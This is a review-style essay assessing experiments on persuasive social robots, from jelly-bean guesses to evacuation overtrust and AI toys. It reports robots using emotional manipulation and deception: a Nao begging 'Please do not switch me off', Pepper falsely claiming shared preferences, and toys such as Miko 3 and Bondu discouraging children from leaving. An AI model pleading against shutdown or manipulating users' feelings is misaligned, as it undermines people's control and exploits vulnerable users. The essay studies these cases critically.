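About a quarter of those who heard the guilt message switched drinks, more than in the other groups. But the differences between the three appeals were not statistically significant (p = 0.576). If the appeals worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time.

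The researchers nevertheless conclude in their discussion that guilt "worked the best" at changing people's selection, and they make a similar claim in their abstract. Their test doesn't support that conclusion or the opposite claim, in their results section, that all the messages "perform equally". With about 69 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also describe guilt in the discussion as significantly more manipulative than the factual message, although the significant comparison in the results is between guilt and humour.

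A more basic problem is that the guilt message barely appealed to guilt. Students who had picked Hyped-Up heard that studies link high sugar intake to type 2 diabetes and weight gain, and that Energise had less sugar, which most people would call a health warning. When the researchers tested the messages beforehand on 35 other students, the guilt message scored 4.06 out of 7 for evoking guilt, barely above the middle of the scale. The study therefore came closer to comparing two sets of facts than to comparing guilt with facts.

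The students were also unusually alert to the robot's persuasion because they had to write a report, worth 10% of their mark for the unit, on which appeal it had used and whether it was effective. That makes them a poor guide to how someone buying a drink would respond. We can also learn little from the experiment about what would happen if a robot told a mother that her daughter was lying awake because of her.

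### Asking people to get out of the way

A robot's displays of emotion could matter more when it asks for help than when it guesses the number of beans. According to *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, a person's sad expression can convey disappointment and signal a need for help, which makes others more willing to agree to a request.

Babel and colleagues tried this with cleaning robots in their 2021 paper. In two online experiments, 61 people imagined blocking a cleaner's way at a railway station and 93 imagined doing so in a kitchen. They watched videos of approaching robots, with a human cleaner for comparison. The station robots were an industrial floor cleaner, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid Pepper. Participants then read what the cleaner did or said.

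At the station, the robot appealed to sympathy by saying, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." In the humorous kitchen version, it promised that if the person left now, it could vacuum quickly and party with them afterwards. In other versions, the robot explained why it needed the space, asked politely, gave an order or made a threat. At the station it threatened to call security, and in the kitchen to go on strike.

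Pleasant and neutral requests were more acceptable and more effective than hostile ones, although the researchers had expected threats, commands and nagging to get results despite annoying people. Some of the threats and commands provoked fear and reactance. Appeals to sympathy were acceptable in only one of the two settings.

This doesn't establish that sympathy or humour is better than an explanation. The researchers grouped both with saying please, saying thank you and apologising, so ordinary politeness may account for much of the group's success. The explanations belonged to the neutral group, which also did well. Participants answered on a laptop, choosing from responses that ranged from getting out of the way immediately to staying put, and never had to act on their answers. On average, only about twenty people rated each request in the station experiment.

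### Kindness, similarity and expertise

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Effective persuasion strategies for socially assistive robots*, measured people's behaviour. A Pepper robot with a hidden operator asked each person to do an exercise for tennis elbow, turning the wrist over and back. People could stop whenever they liked, and the robot ended the session after 30 turns. Before the exercise, it made conversation in one of four ways.

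| What Pepper talked about | People | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill: asked how they felt, and said it was glad or sorry to hear it | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity: claimed to share their preferences about exercise | 20 | 25.3 |
| Expertise: said physiotherapists had programmed it, and gave facts about tennis elbow | 20 | 19.5 |
| Neutral: its own height and weight, transport in Bristol, the weather | 22 | 15.1 |

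Ten extra turns is a large effect for a minute or so of small talk. Goodwill and similarity both did significantly better than the neutral conversation, and expertise did not. But the difference between expertise and the two friendlier approaches was not significant either, so these results don't establish that warmth persuades people more than facts do. The limit of 30 turns may have hidden some of that difference, since people in the friendlier groups had less room to go higher. On the other hand, the neutral conversation was a weak comparison, because talking about car travel does little to interest people in wrist exercises.

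The similarity version relied on deception. Pepper asked people whether they preferred to exercise alone or with others, indoors or outdoors, then always said it had chosen the same answer. Goodwill also involved claims of feeling, such as Pepper saying it was pleased to meet the person.

About half the people who heard these lines thought them not very genuine or not genuine at all. One of the others said she knew that "somebody else programmed it to be genuine, but I'm ok with that". Ratings of the robot's credibility and likeability did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people who liked the robot more did not do more turns. Winkle and colleagues suspect the questionnaire partly explains these results. Answers to the questions about goodwill were not at all consistent with one another, and some people found it odd to say whether a machine was honest. Anyone relying on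 the ratings alone would have concluded that the robot's small talk made no difference.

In *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues compared jokes with facts when people had a real choice to make. Two identical-looking Emys robots, which have expressive mechanical faces, each promoted a different box of coffee capsules to 51 people. One told jokes, which the researchers treated as a social reward, and the other described the quality of its coffee. No robot promoted the third box. People saw the two robots as differing in warmth and competence, but the robots were similarly persuasive. As with the jelly beans, people couldn't see what was in the boxes, so they had little other information to base their choice on.

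Getting someone to take a worse option is a harder and more worrying test. In *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots* (2020), a robot that used rewards or punishments got people to choose a less desirable option. In a 2021 experiment, Saunderson and Nejat found that a robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. But rewards and penalties can change what a choice is worth to someone, so we can't learn much from either result about feelings as such.

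A robot can also put emotion into its tone without asking anyone to make it happy. In *Eliciting Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue by Multimodal Emotional Robot*, Asai, Yoshino and colleagues (2021) had 22 people talk to six versions of a robot that urged them to take up jogging. Some versions were angry, sad or happy, and one was neutral. People found the emotional versions more expressive, and both the angry and the happy robot seemed more considerate than the neutral one. But using a single emotion did not make the robot significantly more persuasive. Most people agreed to jog whatever emotion it expressed, which left little room for improvement. The researchers noted that some of them probably never exercised.

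### What a robot can do with arguments

In most of these experiments, the factual robot said only a sentence or two, which is typical of the field. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) cites a 2022 review of 54 studies of persuasion by robots, only one of which even partly examined structured argument. If researchers give the emotional robot a good line and the factual robot a poor one, the emotional robot's success is weak evidence that emotion persuades better than facts.

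González-Oliveras and colleagues gave their robot proper arguments. Forty Swedish high-school students each sat alone with a Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face, and judged whether eight statements about electric circuits were true or false. The robot ran without a hidden operator. For each statement, the student gave a preliminary answer, heard the robot's view and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. The robot argued for the correct answer on six statements and for the wrong answer on the two easiest.

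The students disagreed with the robot 139 times and gave way in 117 of those cases (84%). On the two questions where the robot was wrong, they gave way in 34 of 45 disagreements (76%). After adjusting for question difficulty and student ability, the researchers found no significant difference between how readily students followed correct and incorrect arguments. Stronger students were no better at resisting than weaker ones.

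The study had no comparison group of students who reconsidered their answers without the robot, but the researchers used earlier test results, available for most students, to predict how well each one should do. After talking to the robot, 75% did better than predicted on the questions the robot got right and worse on the ones it got wrong. So the robot changed students' answers without asking for sympathy or claiming to be happy.

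Even here, how certain the robot seemed also affected whether students gave way. On four of the questions, the researchers varied its apparent certainty through its wording, the speed of its speech and its expression. The robot was always right, and its underlying argument stayed the same. Students gave way in 94.4% of disagreements when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. There were only 55 disagreements on these questions, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between certain and uncertain was statistically significant.

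Students who used language models more than average were also more likely to follow the robot, especially when it was wrong. This could be a chance result, because the researchers looked at many personal characteristics in only 40 students.

The same researchers had already seen something similar in a mathematics experiment, where a robot's arguments led a large majority of students to accept an incorrect solution. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes how they tried to limit the robot's influence to its arguments. The robot acted as a fellow student, asked questions, hedged its suggestions and never told anyone that all the other students had agreed. A hidden operator chose what the robot said, but only from prepared lines.

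These experiments give reason to doubt that factual persuasion is a safe alternative to emotional appeals. A student can accept a bad argument about voltage and end up with the wrong answer, even though she could have checked the argument. The experiments don't show that facts persuade people more than emotional appeals do, because none of the robots made an emotional appeal.

Facts and emotional appeals are even harder to compare when robots run on language models, because these robots can mix facts, compliments and sympathy in a single reply. After the small 2025 pilot with a generative Pepper robot, Vonschallen and colleagues asked participants what would have made the robot more persuasive. All twelve agreed that it should know more about them personally.

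### How far to trust these experiments

The experiments differ a good deal in what they counted as influence.

| Experiment | People | What counted as influence |
|---|---|---|
| Jelly beans, Saunderson and Nejat | 200 in the 2019 study | How the robots affected people's estimates |
| Energy drinks, *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages* | 206 | Switching brands on a questionnaire |
| Cleaning robots, Babel and colleagues | 61 and 93 | What people said they would do |
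| Wrist exercise, Winkle and colleagues | 90 | Number of wrist turns |
| Coffee, Hashemian and colleagues | 51 | Which box people chose |
| Jogging, Asai and colleagues | 22 | Agreeing to exercise |
| Electric circuits, González-Oliveras and colleagues | 40 | Changing a true-or-false answer |

People did more than give an answer only in the wrist exercise and coffee experiments, and neither activity can have mattered much to them. The field has long had this weakness: Liu and colleagues reviewed 60 experiments on persuasive robots and found that most research until 2019 used abstract tasks such as the desert-survival ranking.

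It is hard to say whether these low-stakes experiments overstate or understate the effect of emotional appeals. People who don't care about jelly beans have no reason to resist a robot, so the experiments may exaggerate what a plea can do. But they could also understate it, because the robots had no shared history with the participants and no information about their personal lives, such as an illness or a daughter.

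The participants were mostly young. Everyone in the drinks and circuits experiments was a student, as were 89% of those in the station experiment. Winkle and colleagues recruited more widely, but only five of their participants were 55 or over. Most of the students who met the Nao beside the imaginary vending machine had never encountered a social robot before. None of these experiments followed people for weeks, so we don't know whether "it would make me happy" still works after someone has heard it every day for that long. It might lose its effect, or it might work better once the person has grown fond of the robot.

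Hidden human operators are less of a problem in robot studies than they used to be. In 2019, a robot controlled by a person could hold a conversation that no robot on sale could manage, so its success was weak evidence about real products. Language models have since closed much of that gap. Operators are still more restrained, though, because they follow the researchers' protocol. A generative robot might start with a fact about blood pressure and, if the person refused, switch to saying how sad it would be.

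Research on health has at least moved closer to everyday conditions. The 2026 review *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* covers 39 studies, 30 of them from 2019 or later. It excluded experiments run entirely online and required each study to measure changes in health behaviour or something closely related, such as motivation.

Most of these robots were coaches. The robot gave feedback on how the person was doing in 23 studies and gave instructions for exercises in 19. Twenty-two studies were about physical activity, many of them about light exercise such as squats or arm movements. Only two studies dealt specifically with medication.

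A useful experiment on the woman's pill would give two groups of patients the same robot and the same accurate information, but the robot would tell only one group that it was worried. The experiment would run for months and count the tablets patients took. The researchers would also have to record how often patients told the robot or their doctor about side effects. If they counted only tablets, a robot that got more people to take a drug that made them dizzy would look like a success.

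## Can a robot's pleas, authority or directions override a person's judgement?

People who change a guess about jelly beans to please a robot give up very little. In more demanding experiments, researchers have had robots beg not to be switched off, direct participants away from a marked fire exit, and contradict them about whom to kill in a simulated drone strike. Participants often yielded to the robot in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

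Someone may do what a robot says because she feels sorry for it, because she thinks it knows better than she does, or because she thinks the people behind it expect her to. All three are usually called "obedience", but the differences between them matter for any rule about robots. Stopping a robot from pleading, for example, does not stop people from wrongly taking it for an expert.

### A robot that begged to stay on

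The clearest test of a robot's plea is *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and then answering its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers said they were testing a new algorithm, but a hidden experimenter was choosing the robot's scripted replies.

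With some people the robot was sociable, claiming that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and was looking forward to its birthday. With others it was purely functional, recording each answer and moving on. At the end, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then stayed silent with about half of them, but told the rest, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would "not brighten up again".

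Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with only one of the 42 who did not hear it. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as curiosity about whether it would keep talking to them or worry about doing something wrong.

Most people still switched the robot off, but the effect was large for a few words from a machine they had met ten minutes earlier. People probably gave in more readily because leaving the robot on had no downside for them. We don't know from this experiment how many would have left it on if they had wanted to sleep or to stop it filming them.

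The researchers also timed how long people hesitated before they tried to switch the robot off, leaving out those who never tried.

| Robot's earlier manner | Average hesitation after a plea | Average hesitation without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest that the functional robot's plea surprised people because it clashed with the robot's earlier behaviour. For ten minutes it had made remarks like "Your answer has been recorded", and then it said it was afraid of the dark.

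If that is right, the extra seconds reflect surprise more than reluctance. Other results fit this explanation. People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the decision, but they did not hesitate longer. People who were keen on technology did hesitate longer when the robot objected, perhaps because they were curious about what it would say next. The average of 14.4 seconds is also unreliable, because it comes from only about fourteen people, whose times varied so much that two or three very long pauses could account for most of the difference.

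Some participants may have thought the plea was part of the test. They believed they were helping to improve the robot's conversation, so its sudden begging could have looked like the new algorithm at work. Horstmann and colleagues report no reasons of this kind, though they accept that participants probably felt observed. The experimenter's announcement was also ambiguous. Participants rated it 2.92 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). For those who took it as a request, the experimenter and the robot were asking for opposite things, so a wish to please the experimenter may have weakened the plea's effect.

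Sympathy for a robot seems to do little to stop people from hurting it when an experimenter insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which people had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks whenever it made a mistake. The participants showed compassion for the robot and discomfort at shocking it, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment, where the victim was a human who was only acting.

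### A robot in charge

A robot that runs an experiment does not automatically get a human experimenter's authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) gave 32 people difficult tests of attention and memory, such as following a list of directions and working out where they had ended up on a grid. Each person answered, heard a suggestion from a Pepper robot and then gave a final answer. For half of the participants, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. For the rest, Pepper was alone in the room when they arrived and ran the session itself, while Saunderson watched through a camera.

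As a helper, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women, but when it was in charge, it persuaded only about 25% of the men and 45% of the women. With 16 people in each half of the experiment, the gap between men and women could easily be due to chance. Saunderson told Popular Science that the researchers had expected the robot to be more persuasive when it was in charge, as people in authority usually are.

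University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports Saunderson's main explanation: people did not see the robot as a legitimate authority. Students accept a teacher's authority partly because they think the teacher shares their goal and can help them reach it. People meeting Pepper for the first time had little reason to think either about the robot. Saunderson also suggests that a robot in charge threatened some people's sense of autonomy, which would be reactance. Many looked around for a human when they came in and were visibly uneasy for up to two minutes.

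Another explanation is that the helper had more backing from a human authority. In a recording played in Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, the human experimenter hears a participant's guess and then asks, "Ok, and Pepper, what do you think?" By consulting the robot in front of the participant, the experimenter more or less vouches for it, which nobody did when Pepper was alone in the room. *Authoritative Robots* makes the related point that robots in such experiments need a human authority to introduce them before people will treat them as authoritative.

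Resisting the robot was not necessarily good judgement. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* reports that Pepper's suggestions were always correct, so people who kept a different answer were wrong.

### A robot that urges people to take risks

Pepper had more success when it stayed beside people and kept urging them on. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 psychology students inflate balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a penny, but any pump could burst the balloon and lose the money earned on it. Some students played alone, some played beside a Pepper that fell silent after giving the instructions, and others played beside a Pepper that kept encouraging them with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

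The silent robot made no significant difference to how much people pumped. With the encouraging robot, the median number of pumps was 1.23 times that of people playing alone, and the median number of burst balloons was 1.38 times as high. But people with the encouraging robot also earned about 20% more. The rules of the game explain why. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any point from the 1st pump to the 128th, so someone who always plans to stop after *n* pumps will earn, on average:

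pence per balloon = n × (128 − n) / 128

Expected earnings are highest at 64 pumps. Apart from its remarks after a balloon burst, Pepper spoke up only when people stopped before 50, so it was pushing them toward better play. The experiment did not test whether they would have followed advice that made their play worse.

In a balloon-pumping game, students playing alone pumped less after a balloon burst, but those with an encouraging robot did not. Hanoch and colleagues argue that the robot's encouragement seemed to override the students' own experience. However, students with a silent robot did not cut back significantly either, so the encouraging robot's remarks may not have been the cause.

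Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues (2024) told 62 people playing a similar game that a Nao robot had learned their style of play, though its advice was random (*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*). People who had named and decorated their robot felt it was more their own, but they did not follow its advice more than others did. Everyone's risk-taking changed once the robot began advising them, but they had all played a full round without advice first, so practice could also explain the change.

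### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a fire emergency that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged at Georgia Tech. Volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. With some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

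*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other failures with small groups, telling some people that the robot had broken down and having it direct others toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

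A later experiment by a mostly different team, which included Alan Wagner from the Georgia Tech study, supported the finding. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study without warning the participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

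Most of these people had sensible reasons for what they did. The Georgia Tech volunteers saw smoke ahead, which was a reason to try another way out, and they could assume that whoever ran the building had put an emergency robot there for a purpose. In the main experiment, the robot also directed them to a real exit. Following its directions to the dark room is harder to excuse, but the researchers recognised that volunteers might have thought this was still their task, since they had been told to follow the robot at the start. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the researchers' other guesses, including that the volunteers may have known they were in no danger or followed the robot to be polite.

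In calmer conditions, people do trust a robot less after it makes mistakes. In Georgia Tech's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made errors. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that errors also reduced people's trust and reliance in a Drexel University experiment, whether or not the robot used social gestures. In the staged fire, only mistakes during the emergency made anyone doubt the robot. People in a hurry may judge a robot by what it is doing at that moment, or they may not see getting lost on the way to a meeting as relevant to a fire.

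### Advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a task in which they could not be sure of their own judgement. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, which the researchers did not disclose. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

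In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants switched their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers had been right 72% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54% of the time. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants switched in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

The robot's humanlike qualities made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. Online, people switched in 68% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

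Holbrook and colleagues think that people mostly trusted the robot's competence. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to switch. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Someone who believes her partner is better at a task is right to defer to it when she is unsure. Participants were wrong to believe this of the robot, but they could not correct the mistake because nobody told them which answers had been right. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have called the robot intelligent to justify having followed it.

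In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a human or a Furhat robot. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, about half changed their answer (20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

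The cadets may not have simply been obeying their adviser. The advice also pointed out a consideration, such as the number of deaths, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. Cadets almost never wrote that they were simply following the adviser, and some were scathing about the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which robots in authority got about as much obedience as humans did, which is hard to reconcile with the Toronto result.

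### When people can see the answer

Robots find it much harder to sway adults when the right answer is in front of them. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people often gave the wrong answer to an easy visual question after hearing everyone else in the group give it. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with robots. Gizmodo's *Robot Peer Pressure Is the Newest Tech Threat to Children* reports that 60 adults took the test alone, with three other people or with three Nao robots. They often went along with the people but not with the robots.

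Children aged seven to nine did go along with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. But the researchers did not test the children with a group of humans, so we don't know whether three robots persuade a child more than three classmates would.

The result for adults may not be conclusive. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, object that people are more likely to meet one robot in a group of humans than to face a group of robots alone. So they ran Asch's test with robots in the minority, and concluded that a social robot can make adults conform. Earlier studies that Hanoch and colleagues review also disagree about whether adults conform to robots.

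Still, an adult who can see the answer has a good defence that Holbrook's participants lacked. Those participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown image, and the ones who switched answers had been less confident in their first answers than the ones who didn't.

### Sympathy, trust and deference

It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour why they gave way to a robot. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people could see that a brick had the highest possible value and were free to take it. In about 30% of cases, they instead chose a hidden brick that a robot had indicated. The researchers suspect that people trusted the robot too much, but accept that the players may have been trying to be kind to it.

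Experiments could separate these motives by changing one thing at a time. If people left Horstmann's robot on out of sympathy, fewer should do so when it asks to stay on without claiming to be scared. If sympathy is the motive, a robot should not be allowed to claim to be afraid or hurt when someone wants to refuse it or turn it off, and its off switch should work immediately. Labelling the robot as having no feelings would probably help less, if Nass and Moon are right that people respond mindlessly.

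Limits on emotional language would not have helped Holbrook's participants, since a text box persuaded them almost as well as a humanoid. Having a robot admit that it can be wrong does not seem to be enough either, because Holbrook's robots did that at the start. People who trust a robot's competence need to know how often it has been right on similar questions, and to learn afterwards whether it was right this time. Robinette argues that a robot should also be able to tell people when not to trust it.

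Some other remedies may be less effective than they seem. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, but their own participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke. They also suggest giving advice only on request, which might work better. Explanations can even make the problem worse. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found that people in simulated emergencies were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself. This can help people escape, but it is dangerous when the robot's directions are wrong.

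People may obey a robot in a study because they are deferring to the experimenter, and this is the main reason to be careful about applying these results to daily life. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* mentions a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. Robots get much less cooperation in public places. In research cited by *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*, many people ignored a robot that told them off for walking while looking at their phones.

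But outside the laboratory, other people can take the experimenter's place. The woman with the blood-pressure pill may give her robot's advice no weight and still take the pill because she believes her doctor ordered it and her daughter will see on the app if she refuses. For her, the safeguard is a person who is accountable for the instruction. The robot should tell her who gave the instruction and whom it will inform if she refuses. She should also be able to reach the doctor, who may not know that the pill makes her dizzy.

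## What happens when vulnerable people live with an emotionally expressive robot?

In most experiments on persuasive robots, people meet the robot only once. The woman with the blood-pressure pill lives alone and sees hers every morning, and after a year it may be the only one that asks how she slept.

Daily contact with an emotionally expressive robot can turn its influence over a vulnerable person into emotional dependence. Someone is emotionally dependent on a robot when she relies on it for her emotional needs so much that the reliance harms her, or that she finds it hard to refuse the robot or give it up. The robot always answers, so she turns to it first when she feels low. She may then call her friends less often, and as they drift away, the robot becomes harder to replace. By then, even a disappointed tone from the robot puts pressure on her.

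She may instead get bored with the robot and stop listening. Few studies last long enough to show which is more common.

### One-sided bonds

In 2011, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz gave the best-known warning about the dangers of "unidirectional" emotional bonds between people and robots. He began by arguing that people can become attached even to robots that do nothing to encourage it, according to *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020). Some owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, which have no face, give them names and feel grateful to them.

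The bond is one-sided because, as far as anyone can tell, the robot feels nothing for its owner. Friends could talk each other into bad purchases, but they usually don't, because they would feel guilty and might lose the friendship. A robot has no such restraint, so the company that controls it could use the owner's affection to sell her things.

I don't think one-sidedness is enough to make a bond harmful.

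Scheutz's worry applies best to machines that act as if the bond went both ways while a seller decides how they act. People also love old cars and characters in novels, mostly without harm, but a car doesn't tell its owner that it will miss her, and its manufacturer can't change its personality overnight. Replika, a companion chatbot without a body, is one such machine. When the company behind it removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported something like grief, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

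Attachment can also do some good. Van Maris and colleagues cite researchers who think a care robot has to elicit attachment to be fully effective. They also cite others who warn that taking the robot away causes distress, and both groups could easily be right about the same robot.

### An hour with Pepper

Van Maris and colleagues studied whether residents of two retirement villages were deceived by a Pepper robot or became attached to it. The robot told them about the ancient and modern Seven Wonders of the World in eight sessions over four weeks. Seventeen people took part, and the researchers analysed the results of fourteen, aged 61 to 90. Ten of these had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a non-emotive one, in varying order. The other four met only the non-emotive version.

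The emotive Pepper spoke higher and faster when it was "happy", raised its chin and made larger arm movements. When it was "sad", it spoke lower and slower and dropped its head. The script was otherwise the same, and an experimenter prompted the robot to continue at the right moments.

The ten people who met both versions accepted them about equally and were no more attached to one than the other. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over the month, although the researchers had expected it to.

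This is weak evidence that emotional expression makes no difference. With ten people, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect. Sessions lasted five to eight minutes, so each person spent roughly an hour with the robot in total, which is less than a home robot might get in a day. Pepper also never asked for anything. It sounded sad at suitable points in the conversation, but it didn't say it would be sad if someone left or refused. The researchers kept the deception mild to find a baseline for acceptable behaviour. Their result is somewhat reassuring about a robot that gives talks in an expressive voice, but it is hardly relevant to a companion robot that pleads with its user.

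The ten people who met the emotive robot saw Pepper as more of a social being than the four who never did (p = 0.046), and they agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper" (p = 0.04). However, the researchers compared the groups on so many questions that a few results like these could easily arise by chance.

Two people became highly attached to Pepper. They averaged about 4 out of 5 on the attachment questionnaire, were already attached after the fourth session and stayed that way. Ten of the fourteen participants, including these two, had met the emotive robot. Even if the robot's manner made no difference, both would come from that group about half the time (10/14 × 9/13 ≈ 0.49). The fact that some people became this attached matters more than whether the robot's manner caused it. If one or two people in every fourteen form a strong bond within half an hour of conversation,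 a widely sold product will have many such owners, whatever the average level of attachment.

In interviews afterwards, three people, including the two who were highly attached, agreed that the robot had been deceptive. All three found the deception acceptable because a robot without it would have seemed too much like a machine. The researchers had already explained emotional deception to them, so we don't know what they had noticed at the time. Four people said they would miss Pepper, including two who had scored low on attachment. Those two may have meant the visits more than the robot, or the questionnaire may not have fully captured their attachment.

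Van Maris (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, combined this work with surveys and laboratory experiments. She concluded that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on the people involved.

### Children and a sad robot

Children seem to respond readily to a robot's displays of emotion, even silent ones. In the pilot study *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, 22 children from a school in Paris each designed a necklace with QTRobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. Whenever a child picked a bead, the robot looked happy or sad, and the child could then keep or swap the bead. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

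The children swapped the bead after 124 of 132 sad responses (94%) and kept it after 117 of 132 happy ones (89%). Whether the robot responded with its face, its body or both made no significant difference.

The 94% figure probably overstates the robot's influence. The children lost nothing by swapping a bead, and since the robot's expression was their only feedback, many may have taken a frown to mean "wrong bead". Most children who saw a smile would presumably have kept their bead anyway. The study had no neutral robot, so we can't tell how often children would have changed their minds unprompted. The researchers accept that they can't distinguish empathy from conformity or a wish to please.

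Still, the children treated a drooping head as a request, though the robot had not asked for anything in words. If a robot drooped when a child put on her coat to leave, she could take it as a request to stay.

### Toys that object when a child leaves

Some products already respond like this in words. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and held full conversations with three of them. Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels with a face on its screen. The other two, a rocket called Grok and a teddy bear called Kumma, are closer to chatbots inside soft toys.

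Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving. When one asked Miko whether she could go, it showed a scared expression, covered its face with its hands, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. Asked how it would feel if she left, it said, "I would feel very sad if you went away". Grok answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. When a researcher asked to turn it off, it said it loved hanging out with her but also told her to press the power button.

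When a researcher told Miko that she wanted to play with her friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended this to draw children back in. It may have been a mistake, with Miko responding only to the word "play". In other tests, for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Miko mistook a remark about sitting down for the title of a pop song, and later kept playing "Mary Had a Little Lamb" after the tester pressed stop. A four-year-old about to leave would see the same video whether or not the company intended it.

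The PIRG tests show that toys on sale can make such appeals, though at other times the toys said goodbye normally. The researchers published examples of the appeals without counting how often each toy made them. They were also adults, so the tests do not show whether such appeals lead children to stay.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the Miko 3 robot and two talking soft toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. When a tester raised the subject of overuse, Bondu insisted, "I'm real as your friend". When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several more messages to restart the conversation. When a tester told Miko that she looked forward to their chats, Miko replied that the chats made it "so happy". Miko also agreed to talk all night.

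Actual children may be harder to charm than these exchanges suggest. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), University of Washington researchers describe how eight children played with AI toys on campus. The children first asked the toys questions, then became frustrated with them, and eventually disliked them. The sample is small, and a child alone in her bedroom might behave differently from a group on a campus. Still, a child is unlikely to grow close to a toy that keeps mishearing her, and better speech recognition would remove this accidental protection.

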